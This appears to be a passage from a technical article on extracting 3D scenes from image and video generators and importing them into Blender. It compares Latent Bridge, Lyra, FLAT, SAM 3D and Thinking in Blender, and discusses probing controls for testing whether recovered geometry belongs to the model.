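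L = MSE(Ŷ, Y) + [1 − cos(Ŷ, Y)] + 0.5 · Huber(ΔŶ, ΔY) + 0.1 · MSE(R(Ŷ), R(Y))

The first term compares the values in the token vectors, and the second compares the vectors' directions. For a target of (3, 4) and a prediction of (6, 8), the directions match, so the second term is zero, but the first is 12.5. In the third term, Δ is the change from one frame to the next, which the bridge must also reproduce. This term uses a Huber loss, which grows more slowly than a squared error for large mistakes.

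For the last term, the program averages each frame's tokens into one vector, scales these vectors to length 1 and computes the similarity of every pair, which gives the 49 × 49 table R. The term helps keep, for example, the first and last frames of a circular camera path as similar in the bridge's output as in the targets.

The rest of VGGT-Ω doesn't run during training, so a training pass takes only 0.166 seconds and 3.17 GiB of memory. Computing the error from the final cameras and depths instead takes 5.896 seconds and 31.27 GiB. Training the Wan bridge still took about 1,500 GPU-hours.

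### Latent Bridge's accuracy and speed

Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge with the ordinary route on the same generated latents. The ordinary route decodes the latents into frames and gives those to VGGT-Ω. They also built a bridge for V-RAE, an autoencoder whose latents already consist of features from the image network DINOv3. The paper reports errors as Chamfer distances in metres, which average how far each predicted point lies from the nearest true point and how far each true point lies from the nearest predicted one.

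| Latent | Route to VGGT-Ω | Error, CO3Dv2 | Error, WildRGB-D | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | Through frames | 0.2657 | 0.0700 | 7.92 s |
| Wan2.1 | Bridge | 0.2685 | 0.0699 | 4.92 s |
| V-RAE | Through frames | 0.2583 | 0.0661 | 5.76 s |
| V-RAE | Bridge | 0.2662 | 0.0657 | 4.64 s |

The bridge is about as accurate as the ordinary route, and faster. With Wan, it saves three seconds, which someone importing a single room would hardly notice, because making the video takes much longer than that and the whole process from picture to point cloud takes about 70 seconds. The saving matters more when a program has to check the geometry of thousands of clips.

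In *Gen3R* (2026), the video generator produces separate geometry latents alongside the ordinary ones, and VGGT's output heads decode the geometry latents. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gen3R had errors of 0.2808 and 0.0688 and took about 190 seconds. As they acknowledge, the systems use different generators, so the bridge doesn't account for the whole difference in speed.

Before scoring, the program removes points with unusual depths and points supported by fewer than two neighbouring frames. It filters every system's points the same way, but the published errors describe the cleaned point cloud. If a generated sofa changed width during a clip, the filter could remove some of the points that would show the change.

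A separate test measured how closely the depths matched VGGT-Ω's own, without removing any points. After 50,000 of the 94,000 training steps, the Wan bridge's depths differed by 10.2% on average, or about 40 cm for a wall 4 metres away, though a wrong overall scale could account for part of this. Replacing the mixing step with a network that handled each token separately raised the difference to 15.2%, and simplifying the stacking and expansion as well raised it to 19.3%. Dropping any one of the last three loss terms raised the difference only slightly, to between 10.3% and 10.9%.

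The same bridge also worked with an official Wan text-to-video model and with a generator trained on driving scenes, because both use Wan2.1's latent format. Zhang and colleagues show these results only as pictures. They also say that the bridge can't be expected to correct VGGT-Ω's mistakes, and that it can't guarantee a coherent scene if an object changes during the generated clip.

### Why a latent is weaker evidence than activations

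Successfully decoding a latent into 3D does not by itself show that the generator had a 3D scene. The VAE that defines the latent can also encode a phone video of a real living room, and the bridge can turn that latent into a point cloud without the denoiser ever running. Zhang and colleagues trained the bridge this way.

The latent also determines the pixels. If D is the ordinary decoder and G is a reconstruction model, the route through frames computes

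geometry = G(D(z))

from the latent z. This is already a function of z alone, so a large enough network could in principle learn to compute it without producing the frames. A latent decoder that matches the ordinary route therefore demonstrates an efficient shortcut. It gives no reason to think that the latent holds geometry that the frames lack, and the nearly equal errors in the Latent Bridge comparison fit this.

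Activations, by contrast, could contain a layout before the picture is clear, or something that the picture never shows. Researchers can also change them during generation, as in the depth-layout edit on Stable Diffusion. Changing the final latent also changes the picture, but only after denoising has finished.

In Stable Diffusion, linear probes read depth far better from the denoiser than from the VAE, so the denoiser makes depth easier to extract. Lyra, FLAT and Latent Bridge start from the VAE's compressed code and use tens or hundreds of millions of parameters to extract the geometry.

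Huang and colleagues did not compare Wan's activations with its raw latents, and these results also make that omission more serious. FLAT gets usable surfaces from Wan's raw latents with a decoder of similar size, although it also receives the camera path and trains on different data. Some of the 3D structure that the readout found in Wan's activations might therefore have been available from the latents.

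The generator still matters. If the camera in a generated clip moves past a sofa, the generator has to draw the wall behind it, and the decoder can then place that wall in 3D. Good results show that the clips are consistent enough for this, but they don't show whether the generator uses 3D geometry to make them.

### Where the 3D knowledge comes from

In Latent Bridge, most of the geometry comes from VGGT-Ω. The bridge has about 36 million parameters, while the frozen parts that turn its tokens into cameras and depths have about 841 million. The bridge's target tokens come from a stage that processes each frame separately, before VGGT-Ω compares the frames. The bridge therefore learns to reproduce image features, and VGGT-Ω infers how the views fit together. Since the original VGGT could build dense structure even from unrelated photographs, a plausible point cloud from its successor doesn't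 guarantee that the clip is consistent.

No reconstruction model runs inside the decoders of Lyra and FLAT, but outside networks helped train them. Lyra's frames and camera positions should contain enough information to recover depth, but matching images didn't reliably teach the decoder to do so. Scenes could come out flat, and training with ViPE's depth estimates corrected this. Both systems also guide the video generator with a point cloud made from the starting picture, so some of the scene's geometry exists before denoising begins.

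| System | Cameras | Outside geometry during training | Outside geometry in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra | Given | Depth from ViPE | Point cloud from MoGe, as a guide for the video |
| FLAT | Given | Depth from MapAnything, surface directions from NormalCrafter | Point cloud from the picture, as a guide for the video |
| Latent Bridge | Predicted by VGGT-Ω | Image features from VGGT-Ω | Most of VGGT-Ω |

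Bahmani and colleagues describe Lyra as distilling the implicit 3D knowledge of video generators. This is partly right, because the generator supplies views that nobody filmed and that mostly agree with one another. But the experiments don't separate the generator's contribution from those of MoGe and ViPE. Training the same decoder without the depth term, on clips from a generator that received no point cloud, would better show how much the generator contributes.

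Other recent work deliberately puts geometry into the generator or its latent. *VGGRPO* (2026) connects a video VAE's latents to the middle layers of a reconstruction model and uses the predicted geometry as a reward when training the generator further. *VGGA* (2026) trains the autoencoder itself with a geometry decoder, which shares its first layers with the pixel decoder. Training for geometry could make 3D models easier to extract, but a good readout would then be weaker evidence of what generators learn from 2D video.

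### Using the three outputs in Blender

| System | What it gives the user | Work left in Blender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra | About two million splats in a PLY file | Very little for viewing; a mesh needs a separate conversion | No definite surface |
| FLAT | A coloured, opaque triangle mesh | Cleaning up gaps and badly joined edges | Lost detail and thin parts |
| Latent Bridge | 49 depth maps with cameras, or a point cloud | Converting points to a surface and merging overlapping views | No mesh, and depends on VGGT-Ω's accuracy |

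FLAT's mesh is the closest to something a Blender user can edit. Kupyn and colleagues displayed it in a web browser and on two phones without special rendering software, so an ordinary importer should be able to load it. It is also roughly to scale, because they trained the decoder on scenes in real-world units. It would make a good background for an animation, but a modeller who needed clean walls would probably rebuild them over the imported ones.

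Lyra's scenes suit a user who only wants to move a camera through the room. Bahmani and colleagues exported the scenes as PLY files, which Blender 5.3 can open, and converted these files to another format for a robot simulator. Each of Lyra's splats has the same colour from every angle, so colour changes between views can't hide a wrong shape.

Splats can be turned into a mesh, but this seems to require many views. Kupyn and colleagues found that standard surface-extraction methods failed on most of their splat scenes, which came from short clips. *Lyra 2.0* (Shen, Bahmani and colleagues, 2026) generates much longer videos and does extract meshes, using marching cubes on a grid that is finer near the camera path. It also returns to reconstructing from frames, using a version of the reconstruction model Depth Anything 3 trained to tolerate small inconsistencies in generated video. Blender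 users may care more about getting a good mesh than about skipping the step of decoding latents into frames.

Latent Bridge leaves the user the most work, since 49 depth maps of 560 × 560 pixels contain more than 15 million points, many of them on the same surfaces. But its output is the easiest to check. It includes a depth map and camera for every frame, so the user can see whether the armrest stays in the same place between frames, which a finished mesh doesn't show.

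In all three outputs, the lamp's light and shadows remain part of the surface colours, and the sofa, rug and wall are one piece. To help separate the objects, Zhang and colleagues attached a segmentation model to another version of the bridge. When a user marks an object in the first frame, the system follows it through the clip and labels its points. A Blender user could then isolate the sofa, but its back would still be missing unless the camera had gone behind it.

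## Rebuilding a generated picture as a Blender scene with outside models: SAM 3D and Thinking in Blender

In geometry decoded from a video latent, a sofa is joined to the rug under it and often has no rear surface. To get separate, closed objects, a user can give the finished picture to an outside model that has learned what furniture usually looks like. This requires only the picture, so it also works with commercial generators whose internals users can't access.

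Rebuilding the picture with an outside model gives the most usable files of any method so far. It also gives the weakest evidence about the generator, because the outside model never receives the generator's latents or activations and would process a photograph of a real room in the same way. Anything it adds to the picture comes from its own training.

### How SAM 3D rebuilds an object

Chen, Chu and colleagues, in *SAM 3D*, describe a model from Meta that turns one picture into a set of textured 3D objects. The user marks an object with a mask, and the model predicts its shape, its texture and its place in the room. It approximates the probability distribution

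p(S, T, R, t, s | I, M)

where I is the picture and M the mask. S and T are the object's shape and texture, and R, t and s are its rotation, position and size relative to the camera. The model works with a distribution because many different objects could produce the same pixels.

The first of its two networks has 1.2 billion parameters. It receives a close crop of the object for detail, and the whole picture to help it recognise partly hidden objects. It predicts the object's placement and coarse shape on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells. If a chair 90 cm tall fills the grid, each cell is about 1.4 cm wide. The second network, with 600 million parameters, refines the occupied cells and adds texture. A decoder then produces a mesh or Gaussian splats.

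Both networks use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that turns random noise step by step into a likely result. SAM 3D therefore generates an object to match the picture, much as an image generator makes a picture to match a prompt.

The model can also take a point map, which locates the visible surface in 3D, from a sensor or a depth network. *SAM 3D* (2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, compares shapes made with and without a point map, and people chose each 48% of the time. The point map hardly improved the shape, so the model seems to rely mostly on recognising the object. If an image generator drew a chair with one leg in an impossible place, SAM 3D might therefore return an ordinary chair, erasing evidence of the mistake.

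### Training on shapes that people chose

Such a network is hard to train because few photographs come with a 3D model of what they show. Chen, Chu and colleagues started with 2.7 million 3D models of single objects, each rendered from 24 viewpoints. They then pasted rendered objects into real photographs to make 61 million more examples. In some of these, another object covers part of the target, so the network has to learn to complete partly hidden shapes.

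SAM 3D trained on real photographs last. Most people can't build a mesh, so annotators chose from about eight candidates that several programs proposed for each object. They compared the candidates two at a time, keeping the better one, and could rotate them but not edit them. The final choice became a training example if it met a quality standard. Professional artists modelled a small share of the hardest objects by hand. The process produced about 3.14 million untextured meshes for almost a million images. As SAM 3D improved, it supplied most of the candidates and eventually produced about 80% of the annotated data.

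A further stage, direct preference optimisation, trained the model to favour the chosen meshes over the rejected ones. Chen, Chu and colleagues added it because people notice properties such as symmetry and closed surfaces, which ordinary training captures poorly. The artists' meshes also helped suppress floating fragments and objects with no bottom.

This training makes the files pleasant to use in Blender, but it also determines what the hidden sides look like. The photograph didn't show annotators the back of the object, so they could judge only whether each candidate's back was plausible. Two annotators picked the same candidate less than 75% of the time. *SAM 3D* attributes the disagreement mostly to candidates that were very similar or better in different parts.

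### How SAM 3D compares with its rivals

In preference tests on real images, people chose SAM 3D's objects over those of earlier models by about 5 to 1, and its complete scenes by about 6 to 1. They saw the results in random order, without the models' names, and picked the one that best matched the picture. These results are strong for anyone who wants a convincing scene, though the company that built SAM 3D ran the tests.

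The table gives some of the automatic scores. The first two columns compare each shape with one of 1,000 meshes that artists made from single photographs. The F-score counts points on each surface that lie close to the other, within about 4.5 mm on a 90 cm chair. The last column measures how well each shape matches its picture, using a network called Uni3D on 101 synthetic images of isolated objects.

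| Model | F-score (higher is better) | Surface distance (lower is better) | Similarity to the picture (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3D | 0.234 | 0.040 | 0.371 |
| Hi3DGen | 0.163 | 0.094 | 0.359 |
| TripoSG | 0.153 | 0.084 | 0.369 |
| Trellis | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.370 |

SAM 3D has a clear lead over other models on objects in real photographs, where other things often partly cover them, but almost no lead on isolated objects. For a generated picture of one chair on a white background, another model may work just as well. Like the model, the artists had only the photograph, so for an object's hidden sides, the first two scores measure agreement with an artist's guess.

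SAM 3D places objects less reliably than the preference tests suggest. Given accurate point maps of indoor scenes, it placed 77% of objects so that the average distance between the predicted and true surfaces was less than a tenth of the object's diameter, compared with 60% for the best combination of an older shape model and a separate placement program. Its average rotation error was still about 15°, enough to make a chair look badly turned beside a table.

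The model's training did not require placed objects to match the picture. *SAM 3D* describes an optional repair that renders each object, compares the rendering with the picture and adjusts the placement. The repair improved 554 of 1,027 cases, and in those cases the overlap between the rendered and true outlines rose from 51% to 65%. Unlike a mesh unprojected from a depth map, the whole object is generated by the model, including the front visible in the picture.

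The model also predicts one object at a time without accounting for contact, so a lamp may hover above the floor or sink into it. Its coarse grid reproduces thin parts poorly. The texture network isn't given the object's orientation, so it sometimes paints a rotationally symmetrical object as if it were turned the wrong way.

SAM 3D's output is easy to import into Blender, but running the model requires a powerful graphics card. *How to export a model from the SAM3D playground* (2025) lists the requirement as an Nvidia card with at least 32 GB of memory.

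### Writing the scene as a Blender program

A user can also ask a vision-language model, a language model that accepts pictures, to build the room in code. The agent that made Simon Willison's Fabergé egg worked this way. *Thinking in Blender* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests a more systematic version that uses Claude Opus 4.7 without further training and without a depth network or 3D model.

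The language model first breaks the picture into objects and parts that can each start as a cube, sphere or cone. In the living room, it might divide the sofa into a seat, a back, two armrests and some cushions. For each part, it lists the rough shape, material, position relative to other parts and a plan for building it in Blender.

The system then writes a program that creates all the parts as named Blender objects. This first version is based only on the written descriptions, so it needn't resemble the picture closely. But a missing object, such as a lamp, would be hard to add later, so the system makes four versions and keeps the one with the most complete set of objects and the most plausible structure.

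Four more stages refine the scene. In each, one instance of the model edits the program and renders the result, and a second compares the rendering with the picture. The second instance ignores faults that belong to other stages.

| Stage | What the model may change | What the check compares with the picture | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Shapes, proportions and missing parts | The form of each object | 5 |
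| Material | Colour, texture, roughness and transparency | Surface appearance | 3 |
| Composition | Position, rotation and size of objects, and the camera | The layout of the scene | 3 |
| Lighting | Lights, exposure and colour settings | Shadows, brightness, contrast and colour temperature | 2 |

He and colleagues found that free-form criticism changed from one attempt to the next, so the editing model had no consistent target. The checking model must therefore list specific corrections and approve the stage once the program satisfies them. If the rounds run out first, it picks the best attempt so far.

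Every object in the finished file has a name and its own material, and the lights are separate. He and colleagues moved objects, changed the lighting and shook a table so that the mugs on it slid, without repairing a mesh.

### Measured results and their limits

The main comparison is with VIGA, an earlier system in which a language model revises the whole scene at once. One version of VIGA also uses SAM 3D to make the objects. All the systems used the same language model. The test pictures show seven scenes from a standard set of computer-rendered objects, listed as NeRF, and 13 object-centred scenes from the Edit3D collection. The table gives PSNR and a CLIP score, which measures similarity of content, and higher is better for both.

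| System | PSNR, NeRF | CLIP, NeRF | PSNR, Edit3D | CLIP, Edit3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking in Blender | 13.58 | 0.883 | 12.65 | 0.845 |
| VIGA, language model only | 12.33 | 0.845 | 11.52 | 0.837 |
| VIGA with SAM 3D | 11.18 | 0.799 | 12.48 | 0.788 |

Working in stages improved the results on both sets by every measure in the paper except SSIM, one of six, which compares local patterns of brightness. Still, a PSNR of 13.58 corresponds to a typical error of about 21% of the brightness range. The system gets the right kinds of objects in roughly the right arrangement, but their edges probably won't line up with the picture.

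He and colleagues report that, in the version with SAM 3D, the language model often painted over SAM 3D's textures and left the scene in fragments. That version's low scores therefore don't mean that SAM 3D's shapes were worse than boxes and cylinders.

None of the measures is a distance between 3D surfaces. Where a true mesh existed, the evaluation fitted the reconstruction to it before rendering, to keep errors in the estimated camera from affecting the score. It kept the better of two fits, one of which can bend a mesh as well as move it. This may have removed some shape errors before scoring.

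Mistakes also build up because later stages can't easily correct them. If the sofa's back is too low after the geometry stage, the composition stage can move the sofa but not reshape it. Repeated calls to the language model also make the system slow and expensive.

He and colleagues take the results as a sign that vision-language models have learned a surprising amount about 3D structure. They may be right, but the results are evidence about Claude, not about image or video generators.

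### One chair with two possible backs

Suppose the living-room picture also contains a chair, seen straight from the front. The camera is level with the middle of the backrest, which is 44 cm wide and 4 metres away. One tool reconstructs the backrest as a flat board 2 cm thick, and another as a padded block 12 cm thick.

Both fit the picture. With the chair centred in the picture and a focal length of 500 pixels, the right-hand edge of the backrest's front appears at column

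256 + 500 × 0.22 / 4 = 283.5

The rear edge of the padded block is 4.12 metres away, so it would appear at column 282.7, just behind the front. The same holds for the other edges. If both tools copy the front's colours from the picture, their renderings from this camera are identical.

In 3D, the board has only a sixth of the padded block's volume. A common measure of disagreement is 1 minus the ratio of shared volume to combined volume. Here it is 0.83, where 1 would mean no overlap. A shadow on the floor might reveal the thickness, but only if the tool used it and the generator had drawn it correctly.

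*3D-LMNet* (2018) shows this kind of variation in practice, with a network that takes a random number along with a picture of a chair. Changing the number altered the chair very little when the view was clear, but when the view was ambiguous, such as one from directly behind, it gave chairs with or without armrests, with different legs or with hollow backs, all consistent with the picture. *Conditional Single-view Shape Generation for Multi-view Stereo Reconstruction* (2019) reports that, within a single object, the picture largely fixes the front while the random input mostly controls the back.

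*CODA* (2026) measures the effect in a newer system, which receives a depth map as well as a picture. The system reconstructed each object eight times from the same input. In the hidden regions, the average disagreement between the results was 0.347 for objects in fairly clear view and 0.619 for heavily covered ones. The visible surfaces were more consistent. *CODA* also cautions that variety alone doesn't make the completions better.

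A tool that always returns the same back for an object isn't necessarily more accurate, because the picture may fit several shapes and a single mesh may not show that. *RelaxFlow* (2026) gives the example of a partly covered piece of furniture that could be a sofa, a bed or a dressing table. SAM 3D produced something like a bed, while the paper's own method let the user choose among the alternatives with a text prompt.

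*Thinking in Blender* has examples of both kinds of guess. In one picture, a basket hid most of the bread sticks inside it, and the system built round loaves, which fitted the visible outline equally well. In another, the version of VIGA that uses SAM 3D copied a character's face onto the back of its head, a fault also seen in DreamFusion. The language model avoided this by assembling the head from simple shapes, but the back of that head came more from the choice of a sphere than from the picture.

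*GraspHOI* (2026), which reconstructs people holding objects, states that completion from one view "predicts a plausible continuation" and doesn't recover what the camera missed. Someone could still check the back of a photographed chair by walking round it, but a generated chair has no real back. The generator may have represented a thin board, a padded block or nothing behind the front surface, and it could have drawn the same picture in all three cases. Comparing more outside tools would only show which back they guess most often.

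### Sending edited geometry back to a generator

Some systems let the user edit a picture by moving an object in the recovered 3D geometry. A generator then draws the new picture. Even if the result looks right, that doesn't prove the geometry was accurate.

*BlenderFusion* (Chen, Mehran and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to outline each object and another to estimate its depth. A program turns the depths into a mesh and loads it into Blender. For more demanding edits, the image-to-3D model Hunyuan3D can supply a complete object. The user then moves the objects or the camera, and Blender renders the scene before and after the edit.

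A modified version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates the final image from both renderings and the original picture. Chen, Mehran and colleagues trained it on pairs of video frames. They built a mesh from the first frame, moved the objects and camera to match the second, and trained the model to turn the faulty rendering into the real second frame. It learned to fill in missing surfaces and repair damaged ones.

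In a user study, 24 people compared BlenderFusion with Neural Assets, an editing method that doesn't build a mesh. Across 1,294 comparisons, they preferred BlenderFusion 87% of the time, and 94% of the time for the most complex edits. This suggests that explicit 3D objects give people better control over a picture.

Vavilala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Blocks World*, use much cruder shapes. A program estimates the picture's depth and fits between 4 and 72 convex blocks to the resulting points. Each block has 12 flat faces, and a point x lies inside it if

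n_h · x + d_h ≤ 0

for every face h, where n_h is the direction the face points and d_h sets its position. The user can move, stretch or delete blocks. The program renders the edited blocks as a depth map and carries the old colours over to their new places as a hint. A version of FLUX that accepts depth maps then draws the picture.

Vavilala and colleagues tested how well the new pictures followed the blocks by estimating the depth of each picture and comparing it with the depth map they had requested. For 48 pictures with ten blocks each, the average error was 7.2% before a camera move and 7.6% after it. LooseControl, an earlier method, had errors of 14.3% and 14.6%.

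### Whether a good edit means good geometry

These errors measure how closely FLUX's output follows the depth map it was given, whether or not that map was accurate for the original picture. A close match isn't evidence that the ordinary FLUX uses depth, because this version had extra training with depth maps as input.

Both systems also depend on a generator that tolerates errors. BlenderFusion's generator was trained on faulty renderings. In *Generative Blocks World*, the same six or eight blocks could produce several different scenes, depending on the prompt, so the blocks leave most of the shape undetermined. One version of the depth-guided FLUX has a setting for how closely to follow the depth map. Vavilala and colleagues recommend lowering it when the blocks are too coarse for the scene.

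A rough calculation shows how little a successful edit may prove. Suppose correct geometry leads to a good picture 90% of the time, and wrong geometry does so 80% of the time because the generator repairs it. Someone who starts with even odds that the geometry is right should then raise that only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

after a good result. If wrong geometry succeeded only 20% of the time, the figure would be 82%. These percentages are invented, but they show what makes an edit informative: wrong geometry has to spoil it.

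Sliding a chair a few centimetres sideways is a weak test of the geometry, since the new picture shows almost the same surface as the old one. Large rotations are harder. BlenderFusion sometimes altered an object's shape when the user turned it a long way, partly because a mesh of only the front renders unreliably from the side. Complete meshes from Hunyuan3D fixed most of these cases. *Generative Blocks World* also has trouble with large rotations, and with gaps that the blocks fill in, such as the space under a chair. In these cases the generator can no longer compensate for inaccurate geometry, so the failures are better evidence of the geometry's quality than the successes are.

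Even a large rotation can't show which back the original generator represented, if any. If the user turns the chair 180 degrees, BlenderFusion's generator receives a rendering of the flat board or the padded block, depending on which tool made the mesh. Both are ordinary chair backs, so BlenderFusion's generator could draw a convincing picture from either rendering.

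## Testing whether recovered geometry is the model's own

A readout R maps a generator's activations a to a recovered shape S = R(a). S is faithful only if it matches the geometry that the generator's later layers depend on. Nobody can observe that geometry directly, so S can't be checked against it the way a mesh of a photographed chair can be checked by measuring the chair.

Other kinds of agreement don't establish that the geometry is the model's own. A mesh can agree with the picture and still have the wrong depths. A readout can be accurate on scans of real rooms because the readout itself has learned how rooms look. Two tools can give a chair the same padded back because both learned from similar furniture.

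Researchers can still rule out particular explanations for a good-looking result, and they can change the activations and see what happens to the picture.

### Re-rendering, untrained networks and input-only readouts

Rendering a recovered room from each camera position in a clip and comparing the renders with the original frames rules out shapes that conflict with them. But this tests only the geometry visible in the clip. A program that reconstructs the room from the finished frames can pass without access to the generator.

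A readout from activations can first be compared with the same readout from a copy of the network with random weights. If both work equally well, the readout isn't relying on anything the network learned. The depth probes by Chen and colleagues passed this test, but it is easy to pass because random layers tend to scramble their input. A readout from the input alone is a stricter comparison, because it shows whether the information was just as easy to extract before the denoiser ran.

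Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tested the video generators Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of rolling balls, colliding balls and thrown objects, so they knew every speed and direction exactly. They added noise to each video's latent, ran the denoiser once and fitted linear probes to its activations. For comparison, they fitted matching probes to the noisy latent combined with the clean first frame, which the generators also receive.

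At the highest noise level, where the noise had 10,000 times the power of the signal, probes on the input did no better than chance. Probes on the activations could still read how a ball was rolling, except in Open-Sora, which needed a much cleaner input. For gravity and launch angle, the activation probes did much better than the input probes even at the lowest noise level. Their R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, was 0.40 to 0.69 higher in all three generators.

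A probe that read only the 1–2% of locations around the object did better than one that averaged the whole grid. The readout was weaker from a window of the same size on the opposite side of the frame, especially if that window stayed still instead of mirroring the object's movement. The probes were therefore not just picking up information spread evenly over the frame.

Using a linear probe on the input as the baseline can still overstate the denoiser's contribution. The noisy latent contains many thousands of numbers, and a network that pools them can detect a signal too weak or too tangled for a weighted sum. In that case, the denoiser has made the information easy to read, but a larger readout might have extracted it directly from the latent. The fair baseline for a transformer readout is therefore the same transformer trained on raw latents, a comparison that Huang and colleagues left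 out of their study of Wan.

### Control tasks

A powerful readout can learn a task from almost any input that identifies what it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with language, where a common test is to read each word's part of speech from a network's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. Every occurrence of "dog" might get tag 17, whatever its role in the sentence. No rule of grammar can predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

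selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, uses the same definition and warns that a probe with low selectivity may have used features unrelated to the property being probed.

The results for the activations of ELMo, an early language model, show why the second score matters.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
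|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes predicted parts of speech about equally well. But the large nonlinear one also memorised most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode grammar.

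A control task for depth could give each kind of object a random depth that stays the same in every picture. All sofas might be at 0.3 and all lamps at 0.9. A readout that learned these values would be recognising objects and looking up a number for each. It could also estimate depth from the kind of object on real depth maps, because rugs are usually near and ceilings are usually far.

A simpler control shuffles the correct answers. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which reads geographical locations from language models, trains its probes on shuffled targets ten times and calculates

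error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

Shuffling depth maps between pictures would be particularly useful because it would preserve their average layout, in which lower parts of the frame tend to be nearer. If the activations carried position in the frame, a probe trained on shuffled maps could learn this average and do better than a constant guess. Its error would show how well a probe can do from position alone, which is the comparison missing from the Stable Diffusion study. The real probe's error was 0.47 at the last step. If the error with shuffled maps were 0.80, a made-up figure for illustration, the error reduction would be 1 − 0.47/0.80 ≈ 41%.

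Kneifl and colleagues shuffled their targets between videos, and the average R² fell to −0.056, slightly worse than always guessing the mean. When Ding shuffled the viewing directions, the shared plane disappeared.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task's random labels must come from the probe alone, since the representation may make those labels easier to learn. Its method, which reads parts of speech by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on randomly tagged words. That made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Similarly, if an image generator's activations identify sofas very clearly, a probe can easily learn a table of random sofa depths, so low selectivity may partly reflect the generator's good object recognition.

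### Limits on probe capacity

If the readout that maps activations to the world is complex enough, it could find a world model almost anywhere. The obvious remedy is a smaller readout. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which proposes a definition of a learned world model, restricts the readout to a set of simple functions.

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting their probes. Using fewer hidden units, training on fewer examples and penalizing large weights each raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, but only at certain settings. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the input during training, did not reliably help.

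The depth probes in Stable Diffusion have little capacity to memorise their training data. On a 16 × 16 grid, 246 training pictures provide 62,976 locations, and the probe has only 1,280 weights to fit them. The readout for Wan's activations has about 100 million weights and was trained on roughly 15,000 videos. Halving its width raised its error, but Huang and colleagues didn't report how well either size learned a control task. We therefore can't tell from this test how much of the lost accuracy came from Wan and how much from the readout.

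Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on part-of-speech tagging (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage comes from making individual words easier to identify. In an image generator, the layer with the best depth score could similarly be the one where objects are easiest to recognise.

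Even a small probe can rely on a shortcut. If blurred regions are usually distant, it can predict depth fairly well from one number that measures blur, so limiting the probe's capacity won't prevent this. Testing a probe under new conditions can expose such shortcuts. The probes for simulated motion kept working to some extent when the background, camera angle, or shape and number of objects changed, but they could still be relying on a shortcut that holds under all those conditions.

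A probe that is too limited can miss accurate geometry that the network holds. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so its failure is weak evidence that the geometry is absent.

### Deliberately inconsistent input

Paul and colleagues found that reconstruction models can build dense shapes from noise or from photographs of unrelated places. Their experiment can be adapted to test any readout. If a readout returns a clean scene from input that no single scene could have produced, the cleanness comes from assumptions somewhere in the system.

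A graded version of this test would be more informative than one using noise. A renderer could produce four clips of a living room in which the sofa starts 2.0 metres wide and ends at 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 or 2.4 metres while the camera passes. The correct depth would be known for every frame, even in the three clips where the room isn't rigid. A sensitive readout would recover the correct growth in each clip. If the sofa's width came out constant every time, some part of the pipeline would be imposing rigidity.

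When a readout recovers a rigid sofa from a video in which the sofa warps, the correction could come from the readout or the generator. A denoiser trained on real footage may itself be biased toward furniture that keeps its size, especially when noise hides the details. One test is to train the same readout separately on the trained generator's activations, on raw latents, and on activations from an untrained copy of the generator. If the sofa comes out rigid in all three cases, the readout is the likely cause. If it comes out rigid only with the trained generator's activations, that suggests the generator contributes to the correction.

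The most useful test input for Latent Bridge would be a latent made from frames of several unrelated rooms, because most of Latent Bridge's geometry comes from the frozen VGGT-Ω. For SAM 3D, the test input could be a picture of a chair with one leg in an impossible place.

A readout trained only on consistent rooms may give the growing sofa a constant size simply because its training data contained no such examples. Adding some inconsistent clips to that data, with the correct depth for each frame, would reduce the problem. Even then, reproducing every inconsistency would show only that the readout follows its input. A good depth network run on the frames could reproduce them too.

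*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) tests vision-language models on 50 consistent synthetic scenes. Each scene is rendered again with either the objects' colours or their positions swapped and everything else unchanged. Swapping colours should not change an object's decoded position. If it does, the readout has mixed appearance with position.

### Moving a box one metre back

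None of these tests shows whether the generator uses the geometry that a readout finds. An intervention can test this if the resulting change to the picture is specific enough to predict.

Suppose the living room contains a cube-shaped box with 60 cm sides. Its front is 3 metres from the camera and centred in the frame. The camera is level, 1.5 metres above the floor, and has the usual focal length of 500 pixels. A thin pole stands behind the box, 3.8 metres from the camera and 10 cm right of centre. A single lamp hangs 2.4 metres above the floor, 1.5 metres left of centre and 3 metres from the camera.

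A probe reads the distance d to the box as a weighted sum of activations, with weights w. The smallest change that makes it read d′ instead is

a′ = a + (d′ − d) w / ‖w‖²

In the earlier example, weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 gave a reading of 0.6. To raise it to 0.8, the experimenter would add about 0.21, 0.14 and 0.28 to the three activations. For the box, the experimenter changes the reading from 3 metres to 4 early in denoising, then lets the generator finish the picture.

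By the pinhole formulas, moving the box back should shrink the width of its front from 500 × 0.6/3 = 100 pixels to 500 × 0.6/4 = 75 pixels. Its bottom edge must rise in the frame, because the box now touches the floor further away. The box also passes from in front of the pole to behind it. The table compares the moved box with a smaller box that stays in the original position.

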